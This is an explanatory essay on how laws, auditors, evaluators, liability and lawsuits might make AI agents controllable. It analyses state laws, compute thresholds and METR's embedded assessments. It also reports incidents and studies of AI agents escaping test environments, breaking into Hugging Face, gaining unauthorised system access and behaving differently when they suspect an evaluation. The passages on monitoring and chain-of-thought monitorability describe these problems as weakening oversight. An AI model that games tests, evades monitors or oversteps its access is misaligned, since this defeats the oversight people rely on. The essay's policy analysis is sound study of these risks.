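Illinois has the strongest rule on checking compliance. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor the unredacted documents, and publish the report with sensitive parts removed. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. These terms are a clear improvement on those for steamboat inspectors in 1838, although the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, so a developer could pass by following a weak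 framework.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's legislators originally wanted outside audits too, but removed them from the bill. The final law lets the state's regulator add further reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. In September 2026 California passed two laws that set up a framework for independent AI auditors.

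### Are the thresholds already out of date?

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that pose a problem for the state laws. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

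The states count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) as well as the first stage of training, so some of Anthropic's models might still have crossed the threshold if its figure had left these out. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company has clarified that its figure includes them. Most of the year's Claude models therefore seem to fall outside the definition of a frontier model in all three states.

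Anthropic probably counts as a frontier developer under California's SB 53. A company becomes one when it starts training a single model above the threshold, and a commenter on the same post notes that the most powerful Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded it. But the duties to publish risk summaries and report incidents apply only to frontier models. If a Claude model below the threshold escaped Anthropic's control and injured someone, California would encourage but not require Anthropic to report it. SB 53 does protect safety staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any of its general-purpose models, whatever their size.

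SB 1047 would have missed the same models, which supports Newsom's objection to a law based on size. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is a tenth of that bill's and probably still covers many of them, though Anthropic hasn't published exact figures. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if it is capable enough.

The gap will grow if training methods keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, which is below even the European threshold.

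Lawmakers expected some of this, so SB 53 requires California's technology department to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can change them, however. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the threshold itself, which would have been much quicker.

A better threshold than computing power is hard to design. A developer knows roughly how much computing it plans to use, so it can tell before training whether the law will apply. If the law instead covered models that could hack into a bank, for example, nobody would know whether a model was covered until after it was trained, when it might already pose some of the danger. Another option is to cover every general-purpose model from any company that spends enough on AI research. That would bring the smaller Claude models back under the law, but it would miss a small company with an unusually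 efficient method.

### Washington's position, and London's

The federal government has spent more effort opposing state rules than writing its own. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to make some federal funding depend on whether states complied. The order exempted some subjects, such as child safety. A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, and Congress had shown little interest in overriding them. Earlier that year the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Illinois passed SB 315 after the order.

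In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for testing frontier models. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified tests of what they can do. Developers may give the government exclusive access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. Testing capability avoids the problem with counting operations, but a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

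The government can be much more forceful. The same month, the Commerce Department began requiring export licences for certain Anthropic models. These licences control who may receive a model and have little to do with whether its developer can stop it.

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. Opponents blocked a bill for mandatory federal review in September, and the White House accord that six companies signed that month is voluntary. All three state laws would let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents instead of the state's, although Illinois would require the federal rule to include independent audits as well.

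Britain has no law of this kind either. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so the compact won't bind developers for some time.

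### Should a regulator be able to block a release?

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the government to go much further. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes regulating frontier models somewhat like aircraft. A qualified outside body would have to test every model above a certain amount of computing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under this form of pre-market approval, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The power would cover only those four dangers and come with protections against political favouritism.

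Amodei had earlier supported transparency laws, including all three state laws. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have missed the important ones. Anthropic had found that requirements in its own policy that turned out to matter little could take up almost all the effort of complying. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough to justify binding rules, citing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

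His proposal would give a developer a strong reason to build in control, because a model that failed the test would earn nothing. But it depends on a good test for loss of control, which is much harder to produce than a test for a boiler. It also needs a workable threshold for testing. If the law had set the line at 10^26 operations, most of that year's models from Amodei's own company would have been exempt from the tests.

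Another weakness is that the power to block applies only to release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. Aviation law requires permission for test flights because an untested plane can hit people on the ground. An AI law could likewise require a secure test environment and working monitors before a developer starts a dangerous test. SB 1047 rightly imposed duties that began before training.

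#### Who gains from the rules

Critics worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. They have reason to be suspicious when a leading developer proposes the rules for its own market. Large companies can afford lawyers and months of testing, but a new rival may not survive the delay. A $5 million test, for example, would take 1 percent of annual revenue at a company earning $500 million, but only 0.05 percent at one earning $10 billion.

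The state laws mostly avoid this problem because they exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue from the framework and audit requirements. Very few start-ups train models large enough for these laws to cover. The companies also disagreed about SB 1047. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, so the bill was hardly an industry plan to shut out competitors.

Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. The cuts to SB 53's fines and reporting duties suited the large developers, regardless of who asked for them. A licensing system would be vulnerable to both kinds of capture. Amodei suggests that either a government agency or private testers licensed by the government could carry out the tests. If developers could choose among private testers, the testers might compete to be lenient. The 737 MAX, which crashed twice after the FAA relied on Boeing's own employees to help certify it, shows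 the danger of such conflicts of interest. A government agency would avoid that conflict, but it would have to compete with the developers for expert staff.

### Proposals to cap or ban the most powerful AI

Some campaigners think testing finished models is too weak a safeguard. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a ban on training a model with more than 10^27 computing operations or running one at more than 10^20 operations per second. Systems that combined high autonomy, broad ability and high intelligence would face the strictest rules, including liability for harm even if the developer had been careful. Narrow tools, such as a system that only designs proteins, would face much looser rules.

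*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the London campaign group ControlAI, proposes that governments prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. The plan would ban AI that improves other AI and AI that can break out of its environment. Developers of powerful models would need a licence and would have to show in advance what a model could and couldn't do. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a similar ban in Congress, covering systems that exceed human abilities at most tasks or could destroy humanity.

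These proposals account for the possibility that people may be unable to regain control of AI once they lose it. A ban also avoids one kind of regulatory capture, since no company can use its money to get around it, although today's leading companies might stay ahead for decades.

The bans would deprive people of decades of possible progress in medicine and other fields, which would be a very large loss if the danger turned out to be smaller than the campaigners believe. The bans would also be hard to define. Developers already use AI to write much of the code for new AI, so a ban on AI improving AI would forbid a lot of ordinary work unless lawmakers worded it very carefully. OpenAI's agents have already broken out of a test environment, so ControlAI's rule on breakouts might apply to some existing models.

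Limits on computing have the same problem as the state thresholds. According to backslashN, some plans for slowing AI assume that governments could monitor every computing cluster big enough to train a dangerous model. Monitoring becomes much harder if better methods allow smaller clusters to train such models. A cap on computing would still slow the largest companies, but governments would have to keep lowering it to have the same effect.

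### What if people download a foreign model instead?

A law that makes American models slower or more expensive could push businesses towards models from countries with weaker rules. Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting them, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. A business that downloads a model can also remove its safeguards.

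The chairs attributed this to price, easy customisation and good performance. They didn't blame safety laws, which is unsurprising because publishing a framework adds very little to the price of a model. But if a rule delayed American releases by six months, businesses might switch away from American models, and an approval system could reduce the number of people who use well-controlled ones.

State laws can do little about this, because they place most duties on the company that trained the model. California could fine a Chinese developer with no office or assets in the United States, but might never collect. The state also imposes no similar duties on an American firm that downloads and runs the model.

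The EU's approach to high-risk uses is better suited to the problem. If a company in Paris sells a hiring system built on a downloaded Chinese model, Article 14 will require that company to provide a stop control. The law still can't stop a criminal from running a copy in private. Only the original developer can prevent that, by withholding the weights of a dangerous model, which is the strongest argument for testing models before release.

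The House chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. American open models would give businesses a domestic alternative, but they are just as hard to recall as Chinese ones once people have downloaded them.

### Has any law changed a design?

The clearest example comes from privacy law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about a month later with an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans refuse to have their data used for training. These changes had little to do with controlling the model itself, but they show that a developer will change its product quickly when it would otherwise lose a market.

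There is much less evidence about the effects of the newer AI laws. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a framework for complying with it, so the law has clearly led to documents being published. It is difficult to tell whether it has also led to better stop controls or narrower permissions. The leading developers already had frameworks, and any company that improved a safeguard in 2026 might have been responding to the Hugging Face break-in, its customers or its own staff.

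The laws also keep some of the evidence from the public. California will publish its first summary of reported incidents in 2027, but it won't name the companies, and assessments of models used internally will stay confidential. Illinois's audit reports may reveal more, because each must assess a named developer's internal controls and list any material departures from the rules. The first reports aren't due until 2028.

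## Can a regulator tell whether an AI system is controllable?

An independent auditor can check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, and Illinois will require such audits from 2028. It is much harder to check whether the developer's agents will stop when told to. This difficulty affects every incentive to build controllable AI, because a regulator can fine a company only for failures it can detect, and customers will pay extra for a better stop control only if they can tell that it is better.

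A poor test can be worse than none. Suppose real controls would cost firm A $10 million, while tuning its invoice agent to do well on one official test would cost $2 million. If failing the test would lose A $40 million in sales, real controls are cheaper on average only if the test catches such tuning more than 20% of the time. With a weaker test, A saves money by tuning the agent, and its customers trust the certificate even though the agent lacks real controls.

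Volkswagen did something like this with its diesel cars. Its software recognised when a car was undergoing an official emissions test and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions while driving them on ordinary roads.

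### Why a model is harder to test than a boiler

The inspectors who tested steamboat boilers after 1852 had an easier job than AI regulators do. A boiler that held at 165 pounds per square inch during the test would almost certainly hold at its working limit of 110 the next day, whether or not an inspector was on board. The test was also fairly safe. The water inside barely compresses, so a weak boiler usually leaked or split instead of exploding.

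Testers can't design a single trial that is harder on an AI agent than anything it will meet in use, so they have to rely on many trials. If the invoice agent obeys a stop command in all of 1,000 trials, they can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 3 times in 1,000. If customers pressed stop 100,000 times a day, that rate would still allow about 300 failures a day. The estimate holds only if the trials resemble real use and the agent behaves the same way in both.

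There is reason to doubt that a regulator can tell whether an AI system is controllable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion, and it may do the right thing either way. But if it does act on the suspicion, the test results could be badly distorted. In an invented example, an agent always obeys the stop command when it suspects a test and ignores it 2 percent of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of trials, it will fail in only 0.08 percent of them, and a set of 1,000 trials would have a 45 percent chance of showing no failures. For customers whose requests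 never made it suspicious, the agent would ignore one stop command in 50.

It is unclear how far this applies to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to score its audit transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that the model suspected a test. A score of 6 or more means the suspicion was connected to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models, cheema reports. The scores don't show whether the model would have chosen better or worse without the suspicion.

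Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, the model that acted against real people during AISI's hacking exercise. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic, which have studied the same models, disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the newer models were aware of being tested. A regulator would want to reward only better training, but would see the same test results in both cases.

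Disclosure rules alone may not let a regulator tell whether an AI system is controllable. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares today's models with COMPAS, a statistical tool that some American courts consult in sentencing. COMPAS is hard to assess because its formula is a trade secret. If the maker had to disclose the formula, any competent statistician could check it. Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs isn't enough to assess it if the model adjusts its behaviour when it detects a test.

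Narrow AI systems are easier to judge. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. About three quarters were for radiology, and none used generative AI. Rost thinks the agency's reviewers can still assess how well most such devices perform, and he rates accountability here as the strongest of the six arrangements he studied. The ratings are his judgement alone, and he admits that six cases can't show whether oversight of frontier models is weak because the models are so capable or because the institutions are so new.

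### Tests that run out

Testers are better at finding out what a model can do than whether it will misbehave. Tests for misbehaviour "are still nascent", according to AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which AISI gave models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. The team also had to examine whether the models could tell the simulation from real use, because otherwise it couldn't know how far to trust a good result.

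Capability tests also have limits. In June METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

Anthropic has had similar trouble with its own thresholds. When it dropped its promise to pause, it said pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It later concluded that Mythos 5 fell below its threshold for helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

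A law can't remove this kind of doubt, but it can determine who is disadvantaged by it. When medicines need approval before they can be sold, doubt counts against the manufacturer. If a regulator instead has to prove that a model has crossed a threshold before any duty applies, doubt favours the developer, which also holds most of the evidence.

Testing before release is only one part of oversight. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, adds monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. Monitoring could make up for some weaknesses of tests, because it covers what an agent does in actual use. But monitoring is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A regulator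 that approved a monitoring system for one model would therefore need to check it again for the next.

Dangerous tests also need good controls. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident with Mythos 5. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing. A new regulator would have to put many of these controls in place before it could run such tests safely.

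### Who checks now

Small organisations invited by the developers do much of the outside checking. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks and equipment in its offices. They can use internal tools with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in certain predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

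Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI followed in mid-November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

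Redactions can remove most of a report's value to outsiders. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they have to take METR's word for how well the redacted evidence supports the conclusions. Redactions were far less of a problem in METR's earlier pilot with four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

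METR does publicly disagree with the companies whose work it reviews. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, which METR thought provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. Other METR work is less independent. For its assessment of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

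*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

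METR can answer some of this criticism. It is funded by donations, and it says it has a conflict-of-interest policy and discloses any conflict it can't avoid. Its May review is also hard to reconcile with the idea that it just does what Anthropic wants. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, and a better conflict policy wouldn't change that. If METR found that Anthropic couldn't reliably stop one of its models, it could publish a warning, subject to redactions, but couldn't order the company to do anything.

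### Auditors and bank examiners

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Financial auditors are another comparison, particularly since the companies in the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors.

| | Embedded AI evaluators | Auditors of listed US companies | US bank examiners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the law require them? | No | Yes | Yes |
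| Who chooses them? | The AI company | A committee of the company's board | The government |
| Can the company dismiss them? | Yes | Yes, but it must tell investors | No |
| What does the public see? | Reports, with redactions | A formal opinion on the accounts | Very little |
| Can they order changes? | No | No | Their agency can |

AI evaluators can publish much of what they find, which gives them one advantage over bank examiners, who mostly have to keep their findings confidential. But examiners don't need publicity to get a bank's attention, because their agencies can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it and remove its executives.

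Auditors are closer to the evaluators because the company they check chooses them and can replace them. That arrangement failed at Enron, an energy company. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work, and it collapsed the next year after its accounts proved misleading. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. It also created a board to inspect auditors, but no such board inspects AI evaluators.

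Auditors also have detailed accounting rules to judge a company against, while AI evaluators have nothing as settled. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare. She added that evaluators who test only a model may miss the effect of the software around it, EconoTimes reports. Two honest evaluators could therefore reach different verdicts on the invoice agent if one tested only the model and the other tested the complete product with its spending limits.

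A regulator with authority and access can still fall short if it doesn't act. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 although federal supervisors had identified many of its weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors hadn't fully understood how serious the problems were and hadn't done enough to make the bank fix the ones they found.

Governments could give AI evaluators more of the funding, access and independence that bank examiners have. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support all three. An evaluator with public funding and a legal right of access to AI companies could publish an unwelcome finding without fear of being shut out.

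### Would perplexity work as a yardstick?

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). As a measure, they offered perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

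Suppose a model has read the words "Please pay this", and the next three words turn out to be "invoice by Friday". Before seeing each word, the model had given it a probability, and these were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. For n words, the formula is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

The three probabilities multiply to 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would score 2, and a perfect one would score 1. (Real models predict tokens, which are often parts of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

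Perplexity has some advantages for a regulator. It takes little computation, and nobody has to judge whether an answer is good. The regulator could use text written after the model's training, which the model can't have memorised. A developer can also track perplexity during training, so a limit could apply before a dangerous model was finished.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, found that models with lower perplexity after their first stage of training can do more reasoning without writing it down. This may have some bearing on control, because overseers who rely on a model's written reasoning then have less to read.

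Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing his company's perplexity figures and offering to collaborate, but he raised three objections. One was that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly as agents if one has more training on practical tasks, more computation for each task or better software around it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) similarly criticises limits on training computation, giving the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one system but might take only 10^24 in another that uses more computation each time it runs.

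Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. The score depends heavily on which text the tester uses and which version of the model the developer submits. A regulator could remove part of this problem by choosing both, but it would need access to unfinished models that companies guard closely.

His other objection is that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which doesn't teach a model to predict text. A company that had reached the limit could still use reinforcement learning to improve its agents. This is more worrying because OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write in their reasoning. A limit could therefore slow one threat to monitoring and speed up another. OpenAI describes both measurements as imperfect proxies, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

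People are poor at predicting the next token in a text. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that even fairly small models beat them. A perplexity of 4 or 2 therefore doesn't translate into a multiple of human intelligence, and the developers would have to negotiate where to set each limit.

Even a perfect measure of capability would not show whether a system is controllable. A clerk could be able to stop one model but not another with the same perplexity. Altman and Brockman's plan addresses this by requiring adequate safeguards at each limit. Somebody would still have to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, though the regulator could use perplexity to decide when that judgment is due.

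### Checks that rely less on the model's good behaviour

#### Incident reports

Reports of real failures avoid part of the testing problem, because they describe what an agent has done to somebody's computers or money. One report can prove that a control failed and help engineers find out why, but a lack of reports is much weaker evidence that controls work, because people may not have noticed the failures or looked in the right place.

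Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests that a configuration mistake had connected to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and disclosed them in July. In August, while assembling material for METR, it found other transcripts involving internet access that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

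The larger search is fairly reassuring, although one of Anthropic's own models did much of the reading. Having to hand records to an outsider also proved useful, since the fourth incident might otherwise have gone unnoticed. A regulator could ask how a company searched as well as how many incidents it found, because otherwise a company that searched carelessly and reported none would look safer than one that searched carefully and reported four.

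#### Inspecting procedures

An inspector can also check the company instead of the model. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes how Apollo Research wants to do this. The developer makes specific claims about its monitoring, and evaluators inside the company test them. One claim is that monitors cover every internal use of the developer's agents, and another is that the monitors would detect an agent operating without permission.

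The first claim would have been false at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's monitor for written reasoning was off. An inspector with a list of tests and a list of monitors could have found the gap without knowing anything about the model's motives. But OpenAI's staff also let the test continue after an alert, and no list of monitors would have revealed this. An unannounced drill might have revealed it. An inspector could order the company to halt a running test and time how long it took to find someone with the authority and knowledge to do it.

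A successful drill would show that the staff can stop an agent that isn't resisting. It would be weaker evidence that they can stop an agent that is resisting, which is the case Russell worries about.

Testers can also measure how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard. The UK government reported that the time AISI's specialists needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Such figures could help a buyer compare two products, but they concern misuse by people, not whether the agent stops.

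#### Proofs about the surrounding software

Mathematical proof offers the strongest guarantee, but only for the ordinary software around the model, which programmers wrote to follow definite rules. Suppose every payment by the invoice agent has to go through a small separate program. Engineers might prove that this program never sends more than $2,000 at a time, never pays anyone who isn't on the approved list, and sends nothing once a clerk has pressed stop. The proof would cover every request the agent could make, including those no tester had thought of, and it would hold whether or not the agent detected that it was being tested.

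Such proofs used to be too expensive for most products. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years of expert work. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, October 2026). In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

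A proof guarantees only the statement it proves. It assumes that the hardware works and that the agent has no other way to reach the bank account, and an inspector would have to check both. It also doesn't show that a permitted payment is sensible, so the agent could still send $1,900 to the wrong roofing company on the list. But a customer could write the guarantee into a contract and confirm the proof with checking software instead of relying on the developer's word.

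## Can lawsuits, insurance and purchasing make control pay?

A customer with such a guarantee in a contract can sue if the agent breaks it. The plumber whose bank details the agent emailed to a criminal has no contract with anyone, so any claim must rest on liability. Liability can improve a design long before anyone goes to court, but only if the developer expects victims to sue and win, and expects to have the money to pay them. Insurers and large customers can reward developers for making agents controllable before an accident happens.

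### How liability changes a design

Suppose the developer of the invoice agent expects to pay for all the harm the agent does. A spending limit would cost $1 million a year and prevent $8 million of expected damages. Holding each payment for an hour would cost another $2 million and prevent another $3 million. Having a person check every payment as well would cost another $6 million and prevent only $1 million more. The developer will build only the first two safeguards. A well-informed regulator would make the same choice, but liability leads the developer to it even if the regulator knows nothing about payment holds.

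Courts have two main ways of deciding who pays. Under negligence, the injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in a 1947 case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A defendant is negligent if B < PL, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the size of the loss. A developer that left out the spending limit would be negligent, because B is 1 and PL is 8. One that left out the human check would not be negligent and would owe nothing, even if a bad payment got through.

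Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Economists have shown that, in theory, perfectly rational firms with full information will take the right amount of care under either strict liability or negligence if the courts work properly (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*).

In practice, an AI developer holds most of the evidence, so a plumber would struggle to prove which safeguard was missing and what it would have cost. Strict liability removes that burden, though the plumber still has to show that the agent caused the loss. It also gives a developer a reason to invent safeguards that courts don't yet know about, and to consider how many agents to run. But it makes a developer pay for accidents it couldn't have prevented at a reasonable cost. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, warns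 that some companies might abandon an industry to avoid strict liability. That would be a loss if their products did much more good than harm.

It isn't settled which rule will apply to AI. Scherer notes that the answer could depend on whether a court treats an AI system as a product or a service. Courts will also have to decide whether a developer is still responsible once a system has learned from its user. When Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT in June 2026, it pleaded both negligence and strict liability, along with fraud, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices (PPC Land, 2026).

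### When the damages are more than the firm can pay

Neither rule works well against a firm that has too little money to pay damages, which lawyers call "judgment-proof". In the example of firms A and B, full liability made controls worth building only if a firm had more than $250 million.

Even a firm that passes that test has little reason to limit the size of an accident. Suppose A has $400 million and has built its basic controls, but a 2 percent chance of a $1 billion accident remains. An extra safeguard that cuts the damage to $400 million would be worth its $5 million cost, because it would prevent $12 million of expected harm. But A would lose its whole $400 million with or without the safeguard, so A saves nothing by paying for it.

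The largest developers could pay for most accidents, but they couldn't compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed millions of people. If it killed everybody, nobody would be left to sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil has therefore proposed that when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, the court should add punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

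For example, a careless way of testing agents might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small breakout that costs another company $5 million. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million, but no court could ever collect the damages if it happened. If a court would award $1 billion in punitive damages for the breakout, the developer would face an expected bill of $100 million, equal to the expected harm from the disaster. The break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of case Weil has in mind.

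The obvious objection is that a jury would have to put a probability on something that has never happened. Weil's supporters can reply that a court awarding only $5 million already does this, because it treats the chance of disaster as zero. American constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would limit the award here to less than $50 million. But it has also let courts consider the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, so a larger award might survive an appeal. The method also needs the small accident and the disaster to have the same cause. A developer that could prevent small breakouts without making a disaster less likely would avoid the punitive damages and leave the public in as much danger.

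### What courts are good at

Scherer thinks courts and government agencies can each do something the other can't. Courts are very good at establishing what happened in one case, because the parties can demand each other's documents and question witnesses under oath. This matters when the defendant knows far more than anyone else about how its product works.

Courts usually have to wait until somebody has been harmed, and their decisions may take years to establish a clear rule. A jury hears a lot about the accident and hardly anything about the people the product helped, which Scherer thinks makes courts too hard on new technology. Lawyers choose cases that will pay well, which aren't necessarily the ones that would prevent the most harm. Each side also hires its own experts, and Scherer says a well-funded lawyer can easily find one to support almost any position.

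An agency can act before an accident, investigate on its own initiative and employ specialists. Scherer admits that these advantages shrink when a technology is new, because the few people who understand it can earn more in industry, and the product may be obsolete before a rule is written. Ten years later, this describes AI evaluation fairly well.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents, asking a court to do something closer to an agency's job. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law rather than negligence. The first bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the second covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

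California's deception claim alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while deliberately leaving out the safeguards it used on its products. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

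OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. That is largely true, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents too, but it's a better argument for investigating those companies as well than for leaving OpenAI alone. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company also told the Associated Press it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in. But California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with redacted messages, blog posts and "just a smattering of publicly available information", according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If the case goes ahead, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over more.

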